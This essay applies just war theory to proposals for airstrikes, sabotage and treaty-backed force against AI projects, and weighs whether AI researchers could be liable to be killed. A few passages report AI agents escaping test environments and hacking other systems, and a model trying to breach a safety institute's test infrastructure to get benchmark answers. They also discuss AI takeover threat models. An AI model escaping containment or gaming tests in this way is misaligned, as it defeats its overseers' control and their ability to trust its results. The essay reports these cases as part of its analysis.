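# The limits of just war theory for judging force against AI projects

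## Just war criteria and the proposals to use force against AI projects

Just war theory is the body of moral argument about when states may use force and against whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* places it between realism, which denies that morality applies to war, and pacifism, which holds that no plausible moral theory could license war's horrors. Just war theorists use the same criteria to justify some wars and to limit them, and they developed those criteria for armies and borders. Since 2023 a few writers on AI have proposed using force against AI projects, meaning the organisations, people, computers and training work aimed at building more capable AI systems. These writers worry about superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some expect it to escape human control, and others expect it to give one state dominance over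 the rest. At least one draft treaty sets conditions on such force that are taken almost word for word from the just war criteria.

Just war theory usually lists seven criteria. Just cause means a wrong grave enough to answer with force, which in modern versions is nearly always an attack on one's own state or on another. Legitimate authority means that a body entitled to decide on force has authorised it. Right intention means fighting for the just cause rather than using it as a pretext. Last resort means that no less harmful means would avert the threat; when applied to a single strike rather than to the decision to go to war, this requirement is called necessity. Proportionality means that the harm force does is not excessive relative to the harm it averts. Prospect of success means that force has a reasonable chance of working. Discrimination concerns the conduct of the fighting, and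 allows soldiers to aim at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. On the traditional view a state has to satisfy every criterion, so even an excellent cause does not justify a war that has no reasonable chance of success.

### Force before an attack

Most of the difficulty with AI projects comes from timing. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, answered that self-defence could excuse such a raid only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate. Lawyers still start from this *Caroline* standard. Pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, can satisfy it, but preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later, cannot.

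In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that Webster's standard was too strict and proposed "sufficient threat" instead. This requires a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Over three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a UN force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, but he considers the Israeli strike legitimate because Egypt had declared its intent and put its army in place, while Israel relied on reservists it could not keep mobilized for long.

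Walzer's standard still rules out preventive war. The soldiers it kills may have been doing something "entirely legitimate", and the hostility that supposedly justifies killing them is still a guess about the future. He also does not count boasting, provocation or the military build-up of an ordinary arms race as threats, though he excepts a build-up that "violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". That exception is important for a treaty on AI, because violating the treaty's limits could count as a threat.

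### Three proposals

The best-known proposal is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in TIME magazine that March. It called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied, in posts gathered under the title *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* (2023), that the proposal was for states to use lawful force with conventional weapons, even if the target state threatened nuclear retaliation. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) restates that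 position and uses North Korea as its example. Countries in the agreement would tell the North Korean government in advance to shut down an unmonitored data centre, and would destroy the building only after diplomacy failed.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from a different fear, that a rival state will achieve dominance through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use "preventive sabotage" to block any rival's attempt, and they regard this as the default regime that great powers are already in. States would begin with espionage, escalate to covert sabotage and, "under dire circumstances", turn to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Trying milder steps first resembles the just war criterion of last resort. But MAIM is a theory of deterrence, partly prediction and partly advice, and a state could follow it fully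 without asking whether its rival had done anything wrong.

The fullest set of conditions on using force is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Article XII lets member states take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber operations to military destruction of AI hardware, against anyone, member or not, who tries to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Most of the conditions clearly correspond to just war criteria.

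| Condition in Article XII | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to | Just cause |
| The action is necessary to prevent the activity | Necessity |
| Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first | Last resort |
| The action is proportionate | Proportionality |
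| No annexation, regime change or resource extraction; a public statement of purpose; an end to the action when the threat ends | Right intention |
| Parties minimise harm to civilians and essential services | Discrimination |
| An Executive Council reviews each action | Legitimate authority |

Right intention is the most carefully drafted condition. A state that strikes must name the activities and assets it is targeting, state what would make it stop, and commit to stopping then. The other conditions are looser than they appear in the table. The milder measures need not come first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government could describe almost any strike that way, since the article's whole case for early action rests on the speed of the threat. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues take a stricter position than the article's, treating military action as always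 a last resort, "after all other diplomacy has failed". Parties minimise civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is weaker than the principle of discrimination, because that principle forbids aiming at civilians whatever the mission requires.

The table has no row for prospect of success. One could read it into "necessary to prevent", because a strike that doesn't prevent an outcome wasn't necessary to prevent it, but the drafters do not spell this out, which leaves a real gap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they point out that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

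An earlier version of Article XII, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets the same conditions. The November 2025 paper mostly drops the word "shall", so "Parties shall minimize collateral harm" becomes "Parties minimize collateral harm". Treaty lawyers use "shall" to mark a duty, but the change is probably stylistic, because the paper also writes many of its other obligations in the present tense. The only substantive cut is a requirement that the Executive Council report its reviews to a conference of all the parties.

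### Pre-emptive or preventive?

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is computation in a building, and though it may be reckless, it is not an armed attack. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered a version of this question for the United States and China in *Attacking Big Data* (Articles of War, 2024). They found it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack, and concluded that self-defence therefore could not justify a response. They were writing about a race for technological advantage, so their finding applies most directly to MAIM. Their reasoning seems to apply to Article XII too, because research does not become an attack when its possible results get worse.

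Corn and Jensen also think that most cyber sabotage would fall below the legal threshold for a use of force. Unlike airstrikes, the milder steps in MAIM may therefore not need to be justified as self-defence under Article 51, though they might still breach the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

Article XII deals with the problem by calling the actions it permits "pre-emptive". It lets a state act against someone who "imminently intends to conduct" prohibited development, but "imminently" here describes the start of the work, which could be years before a dangerous system exists. The compute ceiling is also low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute. They defend the ceiling as a precaution, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Breaching the ceiling triggers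 Article XII only if the activity also aims at superintelligence, but an outside government would have to infer that aim.

Walzer wrote about states and soldiers, so applying his test to AI projects extends it. The projects fail the requirement of an intent to injure. The people who run them want profits, prestige or a military edge, and it is unlikely that any of them means to kill everyone, themselves included. Scher and colleagues largely concede this when they explain that deterrence has to work on actors who "wrongly perceive" recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. The future system might turn out to be hostile, but it does not exist yet and has no intentions for anyone to observe. The requirement of active preparation is only partly met. The data centre is real and the training is under way, but Walzer required preparation that makes a hostile intent dangerous. The projects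 clearly meet only the condition that waiting magnifies the risk, and only if the forecasts behind it are right.

The criteria apply somewhat differently to MAIM, because a state that seeks dominance may well have hostile intentions toward its rivals. But a rival's growing power is the classic ground for preventive war. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel accepted "augmentation of power" as part of a case for fighting, and Walzer devised the idea of sufficient threat partly to replace it with a stricter standard, actual preparation for war.

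By Walzer's test, all three proposals involve preventive force. Writers on strategy mostly use that word already. Rendall and colleagues discuss attacks on a rival's AI programme as preventive war. Burdette and Demelash use the term in the title of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, offers mutual restraint as an alternative to "threats of preventive war". Yudkowsky and the MIRI drafters write of pre-emption instead. They have a reason to prefer that term, since many more lawyers accept pre-emptive self-defence than preventive self-defence.

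Walzer's exception for agreed limits gives the treaty some support. If a state signs a ceiling on training and then secretly exceeds it, its build-up is no longer innocent in the way an ordinary arms race is, and other members can treat it as a sign of bad faith. MAIM has no comparable argument unless the rivals come to share a tacit limit. But the exception applies only to states that agreed to the limit, while Article XII also covers states that never signed and, under Article XV, continues to cover states that have lawfully withdrawn. In *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most agreements bind only their signatories and that a declared intent to strike a non-signatory is "extraordinary". He offered as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that raid, which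 makes it an awkward legal precedent.

### The case for not waiting

A good reply is that imminence matters only because waiting usually does little harm. The danger may pass, diplomacy may work, and a state that waits until enemy troops mass can still defend itself. A state that waits to act against superintelligence might lose that ability. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Rendall and colleagues argue that a system far cleverer than humans could prevent them from switching it off, so the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. If they are right, by the time a government saw something resembling an attack, its weapons would no longer help.

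Some international lawyers already reason this way about weapons of mass destruction. Nicholas Tsagourias collects the main statements of this view in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). Under the Chatham House principles, imminence depends on the nature of the threat and on whether a state can still deal with it at a given stage. The Bethlehem principles add the probability of an attack, its likely scale, whether it is part of a continuing pattern of armed activity, and whether there will be later chances to act with less harm. Lawyers who accept this approach speak of a "last window of opportunity". The United Kingdom, Australia and the United States have adopted versions of the approach.

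Israel relied on the idea in June 2025, when it struck Iran's nuclear and missile facilities, commanders and scientists, and told the Security Council that this was its last window of opportunity. Tsagourias thinks the strikes were lawful. He cites Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, years of attacks by Iran and its allies, and a finding by the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), days before the strikes, that Iran was in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. The agency's head had said in April that Iran did not have a nuclear weapon but was months away from one. On the strict reading of Article 51, which the International Court of Justice followed in its Paramilitary Activities judgment, a state has no right of self-defence without an armed attack. Tsagourias rejects that reading, but concedes that the states that support a wider one may not speak for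 the international community and that there is no scientific method of proving imminence. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, which criticises a later American operation, notes that preventive doctrines of self-defence have been disputed at least since the attacks of September 2001.

Iran was a favourable case for the stretched notion, and lawyers still disagree about it. An AI project would lack nearly everything that Tsagourias relies on. Its builders have not threatened to destroy anyone, and their work does not follow a pattern of earlier attacks. No inspectorate measures how far a project is from superintelligence, whereas the IAEA could at least try to measure how far Iran was from a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to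 2033. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they add that estimates have fallen quickly since. Because these estimates vary so widely, a government could claim in almost any year that it had reached its last window to act, and other governments could make the same claim to justify attacking American projects.

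A deeper mismatch would remain even if everyone agreed on a date. The Chatham House and Bethlehem tests relax the requirement for how close an armed attack must be, but they still apply only if someone is going to attack. That may be true of the rival state in MAIM, which could use superintelligence as a weapon, but it is not true of a company that loses control of its own system, which is the case Article XII mainly exists to prevent. A defender of the article could drop the requirement of hostile intent and argue that reckless endangerment on a large enough scale is itself a just cause. That may be the better argument, but it is not a self-defence argument, and Scher and colleagues do not make it in their commentary on the article.

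## Low probabilities, the one percent doctrine and proportionality

If reckless endangerment on a large enough scale is a just cause, a government that strikes an AI project must still show that the force is proportionate. When the danger may never arrive, the government has to decide how much its probability counts. Vattel, quoted in *Unsatisfying Wars* (Blum and Luban 2014), held that the case for forestalling a danger grows with both its likelihood and its gravity. On this rule, a small chance of a very large evil can justify some preventive action, but less than the certainty of the same evil would.

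The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, thinks most preventive wars fail at this point because the attacker has to discount a speculative threat for its probability. That makes it hard, though not impossible, to show that war is proportionate or even necessary. In one of his examples, an illness will soon paralyse a man temporarily. His enemy has threatened to kill him while he is helpless, and the police don't believe him. Killing the enemy first seems justified, though no attack is imminent. But the man heard the threat himself and read the plans in his enemy's diary, and no government has evidence that good about what a training run will produce.

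### Treating one percent as a certainty

In November 2001, American intelligence advisers were trying to work out whether a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had offered Osama bin Laden help with a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney cut the discussion short by saying that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida get the bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses the remark in his 2008 London Review of Books review of Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. He can see why officials found it liberating, because they no longer had to establish whether a threat was real before acting on it.

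Waldron connects the doctrine to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He writes that some officials lied about being convinced that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but that others sincerely thought it possible and might have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Either figure is far above the one percent that Cheney's standard required. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. This doesn't show that the doctrine caused the war, and Waldron thinks the real purpose was to make an example of a defiant regime. But in October 2003 Cheney defended the invasion by scoffing at the idea that the threat had to be imminent. McMahan takes this as an admission that the threat wasn't imminent.

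Sunstein, who writes mostly about regulation, objects that the doctrine ignores the harm the response can do. He calls the hazards that a precaution creates or worsens "substitute risks". A government that takes responsibility for averting one catastrophe is also responsible for any that its efforts cause. Waldron's example is again Iraq, where the precaution led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and a civil war. The doctrine also becomes incoherent when it is applied to the response itself. If a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as a certainty, so does a 1% chance that the response will cause one, and a government could be obliged both to strike and to hold back.

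David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004), part of which appeared in Russian as Luban (2016), excludes force against threats whose gravity does not depend on the target's deliberate acts, because a doctrine that included them would justify too many wars. Luban wrote before Suskind's book came out, so he was not responding to Cheney's formula. He does not oppose preventive war as such, and Shue (2005) reads the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy. Extending the exclusion to AI is awkward because companies train their systems deliberately but don't intend what would make the result catastrophic.

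Luban's later work with Gabriella Blum comes closer to a direct reply to Cheney. Blum and Luban argue that a state may not reduce its own risk towards zero when doing so shifts danger onto outsiders. They suggest checking whether the state is equally strict about comparable risks at home. Murder kills around 15,000 Americans a year and terrorism about 65, after adjusting for the attacks of 2001, yet nobody thinks the government should do whatever it takes to end murder. A government that bombed a foreign data centre while letting its own companies run equally dangerous training would fail this check.

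Critics of the case for striking AI projects have mostly not compared it to Cheney's doctrine. Haldar comes close in *AI doomers will doom us*, complaining that some people would inflict "massive suffering today" to lower the chance of extinction by a tiny amount, but he doesn't mention Cheney. The analogy fits anyone who would strike over a 1% risk because the stakes are so high, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Someone who believes that doesn't need to treat a small risk as a certainty, so the argument with him is over whether his estimate is right.

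### A sum with invented numbers

In expectation, force is proportionate only if

**(chance of catastrophe) × (share of that chance removed) × (lives at stake) > expected deaths from the force**

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and a strike would remove a tenth of the risk but has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million. The strike would then kill 25 million people in expectation. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the strike saves 8 million lives in expectation and is disproportionate. If the chance is 10%, it saves 80 million and is proportionate. The threshold is about 3%. A government that followed Cheney's one percent doctrine would treat the 1% chance as a certainty, calculate that the strike saves 800 million lives, and launch it, though at the real odds it would on average kill about three times as many people as it saves.

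The other inputs matter just as much.

| Change to the example | Chance of catastrophe above which the strike passes |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| The strike removes half the risk | 0.6% |
| The strike removes a hundredth of the risk | 31% |
| The chance of war is 20% | 12.5% |
| The war kills 5 billion | 31% |
| The strike removes no risk | None |

None of these changes is outlandish, yet they move the threshold about fiftyfold. People who argue about force against AI projects tend to focus on the chance of catastrophe. The share of that chance that a strike would remove matters just as much but gets much less attention.

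A strike may be disproportionate even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Patrick Tomlin's *Subjective Proportionality* (2019) rejects replacing actual harms and benefits with expected ones. The example suggests one reason for unease. At a 10% risk, the favourable average comes entirely from the one case in a hundred where the strike averts a catastrophe. The strike starts a terrible war in five cases, and in most of the others it kills whoever was in or near the building and changes nothing else.

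Seth Lazar, in *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. A government that bombs a data centre can be nearly certain that some of the dead will be innocent, while its hope of saving lives depends on a long series of guesses. On Lazar's view, each of those deaths should presumably count for more than one life saved, which would raise the threshold above 3%, though the argument doesn't determine by how much.

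### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Expert estimates fall on both sides of 3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which specialists in the field gave a median estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century, almost exactly the threshold in the example. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 0.38%. The computer scientist David Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

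Saeri and colleagues' own survey shows how easy it is to misread such figures. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, got 21.5%. These figures offer less support for drastic action than they may suggest, because the survey counted anything above a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. If a million lives are at stake and the strike in the example removes a tenth of a 21.5% risk, it saves about 21,500 people in expectation, compared with 25 million lives lost. Larger catastrophes would count for more, but the survey does not give separate probabilities for them. The extinction estimates are also a poor match for judging a strike, because they cover all AI development over many decades, while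 a strike hits one project.

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, sets out a more basic problem behind the scatter. Any estimate of a risk rests on an argument, and the argument may be flawed. The overall probability of disaster is therefore the estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk at 0.1% but has a one in five chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 2%, twenty times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

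Ord and his co-authors were mainly concerned with reassuring arguments about very small risks. The same arithmetic lowers alarming estimates, but perhaps not enough to help the opponents of force. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's case only a one in twenty chance of being sound, and sees no danger otherwise, still arrives at a chance of disaster of about 5%, above the threshold. That is a serious point in favour of the proposals. It is also uncomfortably close to Cheney's reasoning, because a small credence in an extreme argument decides whether to bomb someone. And the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is a guess, with no agreed model behind it. Deep uncertainty here means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would supply them.

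Evidence from late 2026 makes the danger harder to dismiss as speculation. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to investigate both companies.

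Kraus argued in December 2025 that the case for doom depends on how hard it is to make a superhuman system pursue the goals people intend, whether a misaligned system could actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds one. The new evidence bears on all three to some extent. The escapes show that companies cannot reliably contain the systems they already have, and the forecasts leave less time for safety work. But hacking another computer is far less than defeating humanity, the AI Futures figure is a forecast of ability rather than of catastrophe, and Christiano's "high risk" is not a number that can be used in the calculation. It would be reasonable to raise the estimate of danger on this evidence, but not the estimate of how much danger a strike removes, because none of the evidence concerns the effect of a strike.

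### Strikes that fail or spread

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney considers the case where the United States leads and China threatens or carries out sabotage under MAIM, and estimates the chance that this delays AI development by at least six months. He gives 70% to China expecting to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence, 60% to China then acting forcefully enough to matter, and 60% to America backing down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney makes clear that the figures are personal guesses. He also thinks reasonable people can disagree so much about how bad nuclear war would be, or about the chance of making superintelligence safe, that they will reach opposite verdicts on whether MAIM is desirable.

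A delay lowers the risk only if someone uses the time well. After an attack, the target might move its work to hardened or dispersed sites. Delaney takes this possibility seriously, though he notes that the move would be slow and expensive. The target might also cut corners on safety to catch up and stop talking to foreign inspectors. In that case the strike would increase the risk, and no estimate of the danger, however high, could make it proportionate.

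Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that anyone can calculate such things. He is writing about governments that use AI to help decide on war, but his argument about foresight extends to attacks on AI projects. States have a dismal record of predicting how wars will go. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts alike expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A military victory can also be predictable and still not bring peace. NATO's victory over Gaddafi in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, but the country then fell apart. Renic therefore wants to judge the prospect of success by whether force is likely to bring a just peace. By that standard, destroying a data centre would succeed only if nobody went on to build the dangerous system, and a bombed rival may be the least likely government to agree not to build it.

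Renic also draws on work about limited force, such as a single missile strike, which is guided by a presumption against escalation. Advocates of striking AI projects mostly have limited force in mind, but the attacker does not decide alone whether a strike stays limited. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently, and both might think they could win a war. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. The 5% chance of war in the example could easily be too low, and nobody has a good way to find out.

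In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

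Clark (2025), discussing the study in *Import AI 430*, writes that leaders are most likely to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract on the same subject, uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

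The finding about monopolies is the troubling one for proportionality, because the state most likely to strike would be the one already ahead, and it would be protecting its lead. It could still publicly present its calculation as one about saving humanity, and no one could show that it was lying, because no one can check the inputs. In *The Ethics of Preventive War*, Chatterjee sets a higher bar for preventive than for pre-emptive force, partly because governments are more likely to misjudge a distant danger and more wars would start from "baseless fear or false pretense".

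### Inaction is also a gamble

Those who favour force can reply that this uncertainty is no reason to wait. A government that holds back because it cannot estimate the risk is still betting everyone's lives on the risk being low. Kraus, who is unconvinced by the case for doom, accepts that uncertainty can support either side and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The reply is correct as far as it goes, because not knowing a probability is no reason to think it is low.

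Some people would also count future generations. If the lives at stake are 8 trillion instead of 8 billion, the threshold in the example drops from 3% to 0.003%, far below the 1% in the one percent doctrine. But a large enough war could destroy those future lives too, so they count against a strike as well as for it. Whether a strike is proportionate then depends on whether it lowers the total chance of extinction from all causes, including the war it might start, and nobody knows that either.

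The reply shows that governments should do something, but not that they should use force. Just war theory doesn't treat the two gambles equally, because it sets a stricter standard for killing than for failing to prevent a death. It also requires force to be the last resort.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine one alternative to force, in which the United States would try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. For instance, it could make public promises that carry penalties if broken, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI systems behave. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the gains from breaking a promise might far exceed any penalty set in advance, and that a government that is sincere now may change its mind, or lose an election, before it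 has the power in question. They think America's promises would be hard to believe if it were certain to be the only country to get such power. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, where rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible at all and may need only modest reassurance to refrain from war.

Others prefer to reduce the damage a rival's AI could do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

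These alternatives weaken the claim that force is a last resort when a state fears domination, the fear behind Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal. Such a state should at least ask for assurances and test them before it turns to sabotage. The alternatives are much less useful to a state that fears loss of control, because a government cannot make promises on behalf of a system it no longer commands. The milder response to that danger is safety work at home and in cooperation with rivals, which Rendall and colleagues recommend to the United States. A government that has not restrained its own AI projects can hardly claim that bombing someone else's is a last resort.

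## Firms, researchers and data centres as targets

A government that had tried every milder option would still have to justify harming the particular people its strike would hit. Under just war theory, the usual justification is that the target is a wrongdoer. Defenders may shoot an aggressor's soldiers, for example, because the soldiers are carrying out an attack. Nobody at an AI company is in that position, because the feared harm would come from a system that doesn't exist yet, and the people building it are civilians who mostly intend no harm.

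The system can't be the wrongdoer either. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, points out that a falling boulder or a charging tiger may harm you but cannot wrong you, because only a morally responsible agent can wrong anyone. Unless AI systems become moral agents, the same is true of them, and switching one off needs no special justification. But the case for early force is that switching a system off may be impossible once it exists, and before then the only possible targets are people and their property.

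### Liability without bad intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two main justifications for defensive harm. One is that the harm is the lesser evil, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one workman. The workman keeps his right to life, so the good achieved has to be much larger than the harm. The other is that the person harmed is liable to defensive harm, as when someone shoots a would-be murderer. Harming the murderer to avert the threat does not wrong him.

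A lesser-evil argument for killing AI researchers would not depend on anything they had done. If saving billions of people could justify killing a researcher who isn't liable, it could also justify killing her children if that would work better. Anyone who finds that intolerable but still defends killing researchers needs to show that the researchers are liable.

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company makes its training software slightly faster and thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Philosophers developed the main accounts of liability mostly with shootings, car crashes and wars in mind, so applying these accounts to her extends them beyond those cases.

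Judith Jarvis Thomson's rights-based account ignores fault. In one of her examples, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff, and the man will crush you to death unless you kill him as he falls. Thomson calls him an innocent threat. Though he has done nothing wrong, he will otherwise violate your right to life, so on her view he has no right that you not kill him. The same reasoning makes the researcher's sincerity irrelevant. She is liable if the project is going to kill people and her work is part of what kills them, but not if it would have turned out harmless, however reckless her employer was. A government deciding whether to strike doesn't know which is true. It is also doubtful that the researcher plays the right causal role. The falling man will kill you himself, whereas she contributes a little to a project that could kill only through the later actions of other people and then a machine.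 Causal role matters a good deal to Thomson, who would not let you kill a person who innocently blocked your escape.

McMahan thinks the falling man is not liable, because he is in no way responsible for the danger. On McMahan's account, people are liable if they are morally responsible, through objectively unjustified action, for a threat of unjust harm. He therefore counts a conscientious driver as liable if his well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and veers towards a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but he chose to do something he knew carried a small risk to others, so it is fairer for him to be harmed than for her. A man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb isn't liable, because he could not have foreseen that making a call would endanger anyone.

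The researcher is more like the driver. Nearly everyone in her field has heard the warnings, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that American law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, which would make its operators pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. The article mentions a model that tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible benchmark.

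But in McMahan's example, the driver's car has already gone out of control. He also imagines two drivers who took the same risk, one of whom loses control of his car and threatens the other. McMahan holds that only the driver who lost control is liable, because liability requires causing the threat. With AI projects, nobody yet knows which project will become a threat, or whether any will. If a strike hits a project that would have turned out safe, its staff were never liable and the attacker has killed innocent people.

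Good motives don't clearly reduce a researcher's liability. McMahan considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control on the way to an accident, and finds no principled way to distinguish that driver from one going to the cinema. By the same reasoning, a researcher who joined an AI company to make its systems safer could be as liable as her colleagues if her work in fact contributed to a dangerous system.

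Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, accepts that people who are responsible but not culpable can be liable to defensive harm, but limits how much. Someone who bears n percent of the responsibility for an unjust harm is liable to at most n percent of that harm. The conscientious driver is therefore liable to injury but not to death. Killing him may still be the lesser evil, because he is partly liable and the pedestrian is not liable at all.

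This limit may not protect the researcher when the threat is large enough. If she bears 1% of the responsibility for one death, she is liable to much less than death. But if the harm is 8 billion deaths, even one hundred-millionth of it is 80 deaths. The limit then protects her only if it applies to each victim separately. Many philosophers do treat liability as a relation between one threatener and one victim, but Bazargan's example doesn't settle the matter, because the driver threatens only one pedestrian.

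Bazargan's account at least gives a reason to prefer milder harms. A company's owners and staff might be liable to lose money, hardware or their jobs even if none of them is liable to be killed. That favours sanctions, and perhaps sabotage of equipment, over bombing an occupied building. The guards and cleaners inside have contributed almost nothing to the danger, and a government that killed them would again have to justify their deaths as the lesser evil.

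### Small shares, honest disagreement and pointless harm

The researcher's best defence might be that her contribution is tiny. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers, hoping for a $20 reward, each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres would drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill a helper if there is no other way to escape. Several writers, including McMahan, nevertheless think most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed for it.

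The bathtub case is a poor model for an AI company because its helpers have joined someone else's murder. McMahan's example of an official who writes specious legal arguments that make torture possible is closer. The official never touches a prisoner, but he is responsible for what the torturer does. By contrast, a murderer's mother is not responsible for the murder, even though it would not have happened if she had never had a child. McMahan doesn't say exactly which causal connections make one person responsible for what another does. The executives who decide to train a dangerous system probably resemble the official. The researcher who made the software faster is harder to classify, and most of the people a strike would kill would be more like her than like the executives.

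The accounts differ more sharply over how to treat people who honestly disagree about the risk. Kimberly Ferzan holds that only culpable people are liable, which would exempt a researcher who has examined the evidence and reasonably concluded that the danger is small. Perversely, a colleague who puts the risk at 10% and keeps working would be more culpable, so worried researchers would be more exposed to liability than complacent ones.

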